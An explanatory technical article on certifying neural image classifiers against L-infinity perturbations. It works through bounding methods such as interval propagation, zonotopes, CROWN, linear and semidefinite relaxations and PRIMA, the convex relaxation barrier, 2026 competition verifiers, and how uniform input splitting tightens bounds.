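# Certifying image classifiers against L-infinity perturbations: the verifiers and the role of uniform splitting

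## What does it mean to certify an image against L-infinity perturbations?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry", and outputs the class with the highest score. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and someone can often change a network's answer by altering the picture so slightly that a person would see no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Robustness verification means trying to prove that, for a given network and picture, no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of that picture. Such a proof is a certificate, and a program that looks for one is a verifier.

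The proof depends on how one measures distance. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel value. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses this distance because it is customary in the field. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. This change is almost certainly large in L-infinity terms, because the pixel's value changes a lot, though most people would call it tiny. Faint noise over the whole picture counts as small, so a certificate for small L-infinity changes covers the noise but not the green pixel.

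### The ball and the margin

Computers usually store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers commonly receive it divided by 255, so it lies between 0 and 1. The L-infinity ball of radius epsilon around an image contains every image in which each value differs from the original by at most epsilon. No colour value can fall outside 0 to 1, so one normally clips the ball to that range.

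A common radius is 8/255 (about 0.031), or eight brightness steps. A stored value of 100 may then move anywhere between 92 and 108. A value of 3 may move between 0 and 11, since clipping removes everything below zero. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. All 3,072 values may move by up to eight steps at once. If we count only whole steps and ignore clipping, each value has 17 options and the ball holds 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. Verifiers usually treat the values as real numbers, so the ball holds infinitely many images.

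Each input can also change by up to epsilon regardless of how much the others change, whereas under Euclidean distance a large change at one pixel leaves less room for changes at the rest. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) therefore writes the L-infinity ball as one interval per input, from the original value minus epsilon to the original value plus epsilon. These intervals form a box, which is a square for two inputs, a cube for three, and a 3,072-dimensional analogue for CIFAR-10. Finding the lowest value of a linear function over a box requires no search, because each input can be set to whichever end of its interval lowers the result.

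Neural networks, however, are not linear. A network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. In the networks that matter most here, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is called active when its z is positive and inactive when its z is negative. For a fixed set of active neurons, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, but that set can change from one point of the ball to another.

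What a verifier has to establish is a statement about the margin. Write f_j(x) for the score of class j on image x, and y for the correct class. Then

margin(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x).

A positive margin means a correct answer. The network is robust on the ball if the margin stays positive everywhere in it, so verification means finding the minimum of the margin over the ball, or at least its sign. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) state the problem this way in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Conventions differ slightly on ties, which Dvijotham and colleagues count as safe. The exact minimum is often unnecessary, because any guaranteed lower bound above zero proves robustness, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) points out. It is also common to build the subtraction into the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025)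 does so with one extra layer that outputs the score differences, so the verifier only has to determine the signs of the outputs.

A network small enough to work through by hand makes this concrete. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use one with two inputs, four ReLU neurons and two scores:

- z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2) and z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2·z2)
- y1 = z3 and y2 = −2·z3 − z4

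At the point (1, 0) the scores are 4 and −9, so the first class wins with a margin of 13. In the L-infinity ball of radius 0.6 around that point, the first input ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and the second from −0.6 to 0.6. These inputs aren't pixels, so the ranges don't need clipping. The margin equals 3·z3 + z4, and its minimum over the ball is 2.4, at the point (0.4, 0.4). Because the minimum is positive, the network is robust on this ball. That point lies partway along an edge, and the lowest margin at any of the four corners is 3. Checking only the corners would therefore overestimate the minimum margin, and in another network it could miss a counterexample.

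### Attacks, verifiers and what their answers mean

An attack searches the ball for a misclassified image and takes little computation. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from a point in the ball, repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the network's error, and steps back into the ball whenever it leaves. If it finds a misclassified image, that proves the network is not robust on the ball, since anyone can run the network on the image and see the wrong answer. If it finds none, the ball may still contain one, because, as Kaulen and colleagues note, attacks are heuristic and can miss adversarial examples.

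A verifier can prove that no adversarial input exists within the allowed perturbations, which an attack cannot do. It may instead return a counterexample or reach no conclusion. Many verifiers search for violations and report their results in those terms, which can mislead newcomers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early verifier for ReLU networks, in which "SAT" (satisfiable) means that an adversarial input exists and "UNSAT" means that the network is robust.

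A verifier is sound if it never reports "robust" when a counterexample exists. A program that answered "robust" whenever projected gradient descent failed to find a counterexample would be unsound, however good the attack. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. The field treats unsoundness as a serious fault. In the 2026 edition of the annual verifier competition, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, an inconclusive result earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

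A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The four-neuron network shows how a sound verifier can be incomplete. Suppose a program tracks only the lowest and highest value each neuron might take, treating each neuron separately. On the ball of radius 0.6, it finds that z1 could be zero and that z2 could be zero, so it computes a lower bound of zero on the margin and stops without a proof. But z1 and z2 are never both zero on this ball, and the true minimum margin is 2.4, so the program has failed to prove a property that holds. On a ball of radius 0.4, the same program succeeds. A complete method for this network could go through all 16 combinations of active and inactive neurons and solve a linear problem for each.

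It would rarely need all 16. A neuron is unstable on a ball if its input can be either negative or positive there, and only unstable neurons make it uncertain which linear function applies. With radius 0.4, the inputs of z1 and z2 stay between 0.2 and 1.8, so these neurons are always active, as is z3. Only z4 is unstable, because its input ranges from −0.6 to 2.6. At radius 0.6, z1 and z2 become unstable as well. This is the main reason a larger epsilon makes the problem harder, apart from the greater chance that a counterexample exists. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the computation needed for complete verification grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

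Results for a whole network usually take the form of certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a given epsilon. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and a verifier proves 60 of those robust, finds counterexamples for 22 and times out on the other 8. The clean (ordinary) accuracy is 90%, the certified accuracy is 60%, and the true share of robust images is between 60% and 68%. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's accuracy against any attacker confined to the ball, as Dvijotham and colleagues emphasise for the measure they call verified accuracy. An attack gives an upper bound. If projected gradient descent had broken only 20 of the 90 images, that would show only that robust accuracy is at most 70%.

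The figure depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network, so a better verifier can raise it without any change to the network. Each certificate also applies to only one image and does not guarantee robustness for new images. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a global form of robustness, in which any two nearby inputs must produce similar outputs, but they succeeded only on small networks.

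### How hard is an exact answer?

Certifying an image is very hard in the worst case. Deciding whether some permitted input leads a ReLU network to a specified output is NP-complete, so a method that always did this in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

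Katz and colleagues argued for this by translating a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each listing three conditions of which at least one must hold, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with conditions q1, q2 and q3, because

1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

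equals 1 if at least one condition is 1 and equals 0 if all three are 0. Add up the results for n clauses, and the total reaches n exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. Anyone who can decide whether the network's output ever reaches n can therefore solve the puzzle too.

A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added a small component to their hardness proof that was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that this component does not work, since an input of one half also passes the test. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. This fixes the proof, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, with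 a plain box as the input set.

Shrinking the ball does not remove the hardness either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for every input set that contains an open set, which includes an L-infinity ball of any positive radius. They also distinguish more carefully than most between finding a counterexample and certifying robustness. Finding a counterexample is the NP side of the problem, where a "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Certifying robustness is the opposite question and belongs to coNP, and there is no reason to expect a short proof that a counterexample is absent.

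NP-completeness is a property of an unlimited family of problems, so it doesn't determine how long it takes to verify a single network on a single ball. That time varies enormously. Katz and colleagues tested one network of 300 ReLU neurons, part of a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, at five points and five radii. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for a radius of 0.1. At another point, the check on the smallest ball took one second. Checking every combination of active and inactive neurons separately would have required 2^300 checks, which the program could never have finished.

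The hard cases for exact verification do not depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which a little random noise on every weight would destroy. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network, even with a single hidden layer. The result leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to verify, as Soltanalian acknowledges.

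*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) bears more directly on splitting. It concludes that no general method can do essentially better than brute-force enumeration in how its running time depends on the number of inputs. The aircraft network has five inputs, and a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072. This hardness result is also a worst-case one, but it gives some reason to doubt any method whose work grows with every additional pixel. In practice a complete verifier runs under a time limit, so a guarantee of an answer "given enough time" may be of little use on a hard image. Kaulen and colleagues report that difficult cases often remain unsolved within reasonable budgets.

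### Two meanings of "uniform"

The word "uniform" has two unrelated meanings in this field. An L-infinity ball, the set of images the proof must cover, is uniform in that the same epsilon applies to every pixel, and mathematicians also call the L-infinity norm the uniform norm. Uniform splitting is a way of looking for the proof, in which the verifier cuts a range of inputs into parts of equal size, fixed in advance, and checks each part separately. For example, it might cut a range of rotation angles from −10 to 10 degrees into twenty pieces of one degree each.

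Neither sense of "uniform" implies the other. A verifier could divide a ball with the same epsilon for every pixel into very unequal parts, or divide a box with a different epsilon for each pixel into equal ones. It may not need to divide anything, as when the interval program above certified the ball of radius 0.4 in a single pass. The claim that verifiers of L-infinity robustness commonly rely on uniform splitting is about the method of proof, so the uniform shape of the ball is no evidence for it.

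## How can a verifier bound the network's output over a whole ball?

A verifier cannot run a network on every image in a ball, so it computes with sets of values. It starts from the box of permitted pixel values and works through the network, enclosing all possible neuron outputs in a shape that is easy to handle. This gives a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, and a positive bound certifies the image. The shape is a relaxation of the network because it usually also contains combinations of neuron values that no image in the ball produces. These extra combinations tend to make the bound lower than the true minimum margin.

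A negative bound therefore doesn't show whether the network is safe over the whole ball. Anderson, Ma and colleagues point out in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) that the relaxed worst case can be unsafe while the true worst case is safe.

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to compare the methods. Its margin is

f(x1, x2) = 2.75 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

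and the ball has radius 1 around the origin, so both inputs range from −1 to 1. The two neurons are the same as the first two in the four-neuron network of Kwiatkowska and Zhang. Write p = x1 + x2 and q = x1 − x2 for their inputs. When p and q are both positive, the two ReLUs add up to p + q = 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one of them is positive, it contributes at most 2 and the other contributes nothing. So f never falls below 0.75, a value it reaches at (1, 0), and the network is robust on this ball.

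### Intervals

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which tracks only each neuron's lowest and highest value, as the program in the previous section did. Suppose a neuron's input is z = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, and each xj lies between lj and uj. Then the lowest value of z is

b + (sum of wj·lj over the positive weights) + (sum of wj·uj over the negative weights),

and exchanging lj and uj gives the highest value. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

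In the example, p and q each range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2. The lower bound on f is 2.75 − 2 − 2 = −1.25, and the method fails. Both intervals are correct, but the calculation allows p and q to equal 2 at the same input, even though p reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and q only at (1, −1).

Computing interval bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice, so the method suits verifiers that must bound a very large number of sets. However, it ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other, and the resulting error accumulates because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. A later section covers the use of interval bounds as a training loss.

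### Two lines around a ReLU

The tighter methods describe a neuron's output as a function of its input. This is easy for a stable neuron, whose output equals its input if it is always active and zero if it is always inactive. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, they enclose the ReLU between two lines:

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope a from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The gap between the line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where the ReLU is zero and the line has the value −u·l/(u − l). The gap shrinks to zero at l because the line falls to meet the flat ReLU, and at u because the ReLU rises more steeply than the line.

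This gap measures how much an unstable neuron can loosen the bound. It is 1 for an input range of −2 to 2 but only about 0.18 for a range of −0.2 to 2.2, so a barely unstable neuron has little effect. The gap also shrinks whenever a verifier narrows the range, which is why splitting a problem into parts helps.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope records how the neurons' values depend on one another. It represents each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared terms e1, e2, …, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so p = e1 + e2 and q = e1 − e2. Linear layers lose no precision, because a weighted sum of such expressions has the same form.

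ReLUs need an approximation. The verifier DeepZ places an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, both with slope u/(u − l), and adds a new term for the position between them. For an input range of −2 to 2 the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1, so

- ReLU(p) becomes 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3
- ReLU(q) becomes 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4

Subtracting both from 2.75 gives f = 1.75 − e1 − 0.5·e3 − 0.5·e4. The e2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The lowest value is 1.75 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25, which is 1 higher than the interval bound but still too low for a proof.

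AI2, an earlier verifier, also used zonotopes, but at each ReLU it cut the zonotope where the neuron's input is zero, applied the ReLU to each piece, and enclosed the results in a single zonotope. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes AI2's treatment of the ReLU as suboptimal and DeepZ as a significant improvement on it. In both verifiers the extra terms use memory and time. DeepZ adds one for every unstable neuron, and later layers have to carry them all.

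### Linear bounds with back-substitution

The parallel lines of DeepZ are a restriction. The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1, and two further methods, DeepPoly and CROWN, make use of this. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
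2. Replace each output by one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the margin, take the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. The result is linear in the inputs of those neurons, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Combine the weights and repeat until only pixel values are left.

At the end, the margin is at least A·x + c for every image x in the ball, where A holds one coefficient per pixel value. Because the ball is a box, the minimum of this expression follows directly. With x0 as the original image, it is

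A·x0 + c − ε·(sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in A).

In the example both ReLUs have negative weights, so both take their upper lines:

f ≥ 2.75 − (p/2 + 1) − (q/2 + 1) = 0.75 − x1.

The minimum over the ball is −0.25, the same as for the zonotope. At the point (1, 0), p and q both equal 1, so each ReLU outputs 1, while each upper line gives 1.5. The two errors of 0.5 add up to the gap of 1.

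A real network has several output scores, and a verifier can bound the difference between the correct class's score and a rival's as a single function. Zhang and colleagues note that this gives a better result than comparing a lower bound on the correct class's score with an upper bound on the rival's, because anything the two scores have in common cancels.

Back-substitution also needs l and u for every unstable neuron in the earlier layers, which it gets by running the same procedure from each of those layers. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, the running time grows as m²·n³, compared with m·n² for running the network on one image. This is slower than computing interval bounds but still polynomial. Zhang and colleagues report a certified bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

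A comparison of CROWN with Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines as DeepZ does, shows the gain from free lower slopes. For each of 100 test images, the experiment searched for the largest radius that each method could certify against a randomly chosen wrong class. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average L-infinity radius rose 26%, from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169 with CROWN, while the average time rose from 9 to 17 seconds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even CROWN's radius is less than half of one brightness step, while tests commonly use eight steps.

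### Choosing the slopes

CROWN sets the lower slope of each unstable neuron to 1 if u is at least as large as the absolute value of l, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which for slope a is a·l²/2 to the left of zero plus (1 − a)·u²/2 to the right. However, CROWN chooses each neuron's slope separately, while a proof depends on how the slopes affect the margin.

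The four-neuron network from the previous section shows how much this can matter. There the margin is 3·z3 + z4, with z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2) and z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2·z2), and on the ball of radius 0.6 around (1, 0) its true minimum is 2.4. Linear bounds show that z3 is always active. The other three neurons are unstable, but their ranges lie mostly above zero, so CROWN's rule gives all three a lower slope of 1. Back-substitution then yields

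margin ≥ 3·(z1 + 3·z2) + (−z1 + 2·z2) = 2·z1 + 11·z2 ≥ 2·(x1 + x2) + 11·(x1 − x2) = 13·x1 − 9·x2.

On this ball x1 can be as low as 0.4 and x2 as high as 0.6, so the bound is 5.2 − 5.4 = −0.2. This is worse than both the interval bound, which was zero, and the zonotope bound, which is about 0.2.

Now keep slope 1 for z1, but use slope 0 for z4 and slope 1/3 for z2:

margin ≥ 3·z1 + 9·z2 ≥ 3·(x1 + x2) + 3·(x1 − x2) = 6·x1 ≥ 2.4.

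The bound is now equal to the true minimum. Nothing changed except two numbers that the verifier was free to choose.

Alpha-CROWN automates this choice by treating the slopes as adjustable parameters and using gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges them in the direction that raises the bound. It also optimises the bounds on intermediate neurons together with the final one, according to its developers' description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce in their 2026 competition report. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, so the bound is sound whenever the search stops. Each step requires another pass through the network, but these passes consist of matrix operations that run well on graphics processors.

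In the two-neuron example, the bound stays at −0.25 even with optimised slopes, because it uses only the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

### The triangle linear program

Back-substitution has to commit to one lower line per neuron. A linear program can use both extreme lines at once. This is the problem of minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints, and standard solvers find the exact optimum. For each unstable neuron with input z and output y, the program contains three constraints:

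- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The program adds the linear layers' equations and the pixel limits, then minimises the margin.

For the four-neuron network on its ball of radius 0.6, the minimum is 2.4, because the program's bound is at least as tight as the bound from any choice of slopes. For the two-neuron example, the minimum is again −0.25. The solver can return x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with both neuron outputs at 1.5, because these values satisfy every constraint even though the network doesn't produce those outputs on that input. The network's actual margin at (1, 0) is 0.75, so the point is not a counterexample.

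The full version of this method requires a lot of computation. To get the tightest l and u, the verifier must solve two linear programs for each neuron, layer by layer, before it can bound the margin.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many of these methods, each somewhat tighter or faster than the last. Salman and colleagues showed that the known methods that relax each ReLU separately fit a common framework, and that none of them can be tighter than the triangle program with the tightest neuron bounds.

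The limit also applies to methods that work on the dual problem, a second optimisation problem built from the first, in which every candidate solution gives a valid lower bound. Some verifiers take the dual of the exact verification problem without first relaxing any ReLU. Salman and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks the best bound from this dual still equals the value of the triangle program.

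They then measured how tight the limit is in practice by solving the full triangle program on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time in total. They compared the results with those from a fast one-pass method in the same family, with projected gradient descent, and with an exact solver that had up to an hour per problem. The table converts some of their error rates into certified accuracy. All three rows are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, which classify handwritten digits from MNIST.

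| Training and radius | One-pass bounds | Full triangle program | Exact solver | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 83.8% |
| With a relaxation in the loss, 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

In the second row, the full program certified about 10 percentage points more of the test images than the one-pass method. The exact solver certified another 27 points and ran out of time on many of the rest. So more than a quarter of the images were provably robust, but no method in the family could certify them. In the third row, by contrast, training had already shaped the network to suit this kind of bound, and the triangle program came within 3 points of the exact answer.

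A further experiment searched for the largest certifiable radius on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest adversarial perturbation that projected gradient descent found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2 for every network. Ten images is a small sample. An attack also gives only an upper limit on the true radius, so part of this gap may come from weak attacks. The comparison with the exact solver is stronger evidence because it involves proofs.

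Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. A verifier subject to this barrier can still be useful if developers train networks to be easy to certify, as the third row suggests. But for a network trained without certification in mind, better lines around single ReLUs will not close the gap.

### Relaxing neurons together

In the two-neuron example, the triangle program loses information about how p and q are related. When it relaxes the two ReLUs, it allows p and q to range over the whole square from −2 to 2. But p + q = 2·x1 and p − q = 2·x2, so |p| + |q| can never exceed 2, and the possible pairs form a diamond with half the area of the square.

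To use this, note that ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. The sum of the two outputs is therefore

ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) = (p + q)/2 + (|p| + |q|)/2 ≤ (p + q)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1.

Since x1 is at most 1, the outputs add up to at most 2 and f is at least 0.75. Adding one linear constraint on the pair therefore replaces the failed bound with the exact one. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) derive the same constraint in a worked example in *PRIMA*, for a pair of neurons with a very similar input region.

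PRIMA produces such constraints automatically. It selects overlapping groups of neurons within a layer, typically three to five at a time, and encloses the joint inputs of each group in a polytope, a shape with flat sides. It cuts this polytope wherever one of the inputs is zero, so that every ReLU in the group is linear on each piece. It then computes a convex shape around all the pieces and adds the sides of that shape to the linear program as constraints. The cutting is only used to build the relaxation, so the verifier still has one problem to solve.

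Analyzing every group of neurons would take too much computation. A layer of 100 neurons contains 161,700 different groups of three, so PRIMA uses only a selection and limits how far the groups overlap. Computing the smallest convex shape exactly for a group of k neurons takes time exponential in the number of dimensions, which is 2k. Müller and colleagues replace that computation with an approximation that remains sound and takes polynomial time. They report that, on ReLU networks, PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than earlier work. That is the largest gain among their benchmarks, so the usual gain is smaller.

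A verifier can also get past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation that does this. The triangle is optimal only if the verifier describes a neuron's input by the single number z. A verifier that also uses the limits on the separate values that make up z can do better. In the example, x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, so ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. The two bounds add up to 2, so f is again at least 0.75. The paper reports a substantial improvement on a standard set of test networks, and its fast propagation version proved more than the best possible method within the barrier.

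Semidefinite relaxations start from the fact that y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, which a linear program cannot handle. The method replaces each product with an entry in a large matrix and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, a condition that a matrix of actual products always satisfies. A solver can then minimise the margin over all such matrices.

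For the two-neuron network, let s and t be the two outputs, so that s² = s·p and t² = t·q. Adding these equations and rearranging gives

(s + t − x1)² + (s − t − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

Hence s + t is at most x1 + √2, which is at most 1 + √2, and f is at least 1.75 − √2, or about 0.34. The semidefinite relaxation can't give a higher bound, but this one is enough for a proof. It is looser than the bound from the pair constraint here. Semidefinite and triangle relaxations have no fixed ranking either. Salman and colleagues observe that the triangle can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron, and the semidefinite relaxation can be tighter when several neurons interact. The semidefinite relaxation's matrix has a row and a column for every input and neuron, so in its plain form a network with 10,000 neurons requires about 100 million entries.

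### Cost, tightness and current practice

The table below puts the methods side by side on the two-neuron network, whose true minimum margin is 0.75.

| Method | Treatment of an unstable ReLU | Bound | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | Lowest and highest output | −1.25 | About two runs of the network |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | Two parallel lines | −0.25 | One extra term per unstable neuron |
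| Back-substitution (DeepPoly, CROWN) | Two lines, lower slope set by a rule | −0.25 | One backward pass for each layer |
| Optimised slopes (alpha-CROWN) | Two lines, lower slope set by gradient ascent | −0.25 | Many repeated passes |
| Triangle linear program | Smallest convex set for one neuron | −0.25 | Two linear programs per neuron |
| Semidefinite relaxation | Products of variables in a matrix | 0.34 | Optimisation over a very large matrix |
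| Multi-neuron constraints (PRIMA) | Joint convex shape for a group | 0.75 | A shape for every group, then a linear program |

The order is not a strict ranking, since CROWN's rule did worse than plain intervals on the four-neuron network. A verifier can always run two methods and keep the higher bound, because both bounds are valid. The choice of method usually depends on running time. A complete verifier that splits its problem may need bounds for many thousands of parts, so a fast, slightly loose method can easily beat a tight one that takes minutes per part.

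According to descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected from 13 tools in the 2026 verifier competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, is based on linear bound propagation with optimised slopes. It adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation and can link several neurons. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines slope optimisation with zonotopes, an exact solver and star sets. A star set is like a zonotope, but linear constraints can also relate its shared terms to one another. PyRAT, in third place, uses several kinds of zonotope, and CORA, in sixth, passes zonotopes through the network in large batches on a graphics processor.

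Interval bounds are also still used. Agate, an early prototype that finished last, combined them with input splitting, though its developer attributes part of the poor result to a bug in how it handled counterexamples. None of the 13 descriptions mentions semidefinite relaxations, and none mentions PRIMA by name. Most of the methods still in use reduce to matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor can do for many problems at once.

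SuperSimple, an entry that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote as a deliberately minimal baseline, indicates how well these bounds work without splitting the problem. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It finished ninth, and most of the tools that placed above it split the problem when the first bound fails.

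## What is uniform splitting, and what does it cost?

When a bound on the whole ball is too loose for a proof, a verifier can cut the ball into smaller boxes and bound the margin on each of them. Uniform splitting is the simplest way to do this. For a box with d inputs, it works as follows:

1. Choose a whole number m.
2. Cut the range of every input into m parts of equal width. If an input runs from a to b, part number j runs from a + (j − 1)·(b − a)/m to a + j·(b − a)/m.
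3. Form a cell from every combination of parts, one part per input. This gives m^d cells, and each cell is itself a box.
4. Compute a lower bound on the margin in every cell.
5. Report "robust" if all m^d bounds are positive. Otherwise report "unknown", or start again with a larger m.

A user can also choose a different m for each input, and the number of cells is then the product of these values. Splitting does not change the network or the condition on its output, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) notes for input splitting in general. Each cell is therefore an ordinary verification problem that any of the bounding methods in the previous section can handle.

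A method can cut ranges in half without splitting uniformly. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), verifiers that split input boxes usually cut them into equal halves. Many of them then halve only the boxes that still fail, so the final cells vary in size, and those sizes aren't fixed in advance.

### Why the worst cell decides

Let b_j be the lower bound on the margin in cell j, and let b be the lowest of these bounds. The cells cover the original box, so any image x in the box lies in at least one cell j. The margin at x is then at least b_j, which is at least b. So b is a lower bound on the margin for the whole box, and if b is positive, the network is robust there.

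Anderson and colleagues prove this for linear programs in their 2020 paper, but the argument works for any sound bounding method. Their definition of a partition doesn't allow cells to overlap, but the proof only needs the cells to cover the box, so neighbouring cells can share an edge.

A single failed cell is enough to prevent a proof, however good the other bounds are, even if that cell contains no counterexample.

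### Why smaller cells give tighter bounds

Narrower inputs give each neuron a narrower range, so some unstable neurons become stable and the rest have a smaller gap between the ReLU and its upper line. The two-neuron network from the previous section shows both effects. Its margin is f = 2.75 − ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), with p = x1 + x2 and q = x1 − x2, and both inputs range from −1 to 1. Over the whole box, each neuron has a gap of 1, and linear bounds give a lower bound of −0.25 on the margin.

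Now cut the range of x1 in half. Where x1 lies between 0 and 1, p and q range from −1 to 2, and each gap shrinks to 2/3. The upper lines become 2·(p + 1)/3 and 2·(q + 1)/3, so

f ≥ 2.75 − 2·(p + q + 2)/3 = 2.75 − 4·(x1 + 1)/3 ≥ 2.75 − 8/3 = 1/12.

The same method gives a bound of 17/12 in the other half. Both bounds are positive, so two cells are enough for a proof. Halving x2 instead also works and gives a bound of 1/12 in each half.

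A 2-by-2 grid gives a better bound. In the cell where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, p is never negative, so its neuron is stable and needs no relaxation. The neuron for q is still unstable, but its range is now only −1 to 1. The bound for this cell is 0.25, and no other cell has a lower bound.

Interval bounds also improve, but more slowly. On the 2-by-2 grid, the worst cell's bound is still 2.75 − 2 − 1 = −0.25. A 3-by-3 grid raises it to 1/12, so interval bounds need nine cells here.

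Smaller cells can tighten interval bounds even if every neuron is stable. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a toy network that steers an aircraft. The distance x to another aircraft lies between 4 and 6, and the angle of approach y lies between 1 and 5. One neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is their difference, x + 2y. The aim is to prove that the output never exceeds 20. Its true range is 6 to 16, but interval arithmetic gives 0 to 22. The upper bound is too high because it combines the highest value of the first neuron with the lowest value of the second.

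Halving the range of the angle gives outputs of 2 to 16 in one half and 6 to 20 in the other, which is enough for a proof. Halving the range of the distance instead would give 1 to 20 and 2 to 21, which is not enough. So it matters which input is split, as well as how many cells there are.

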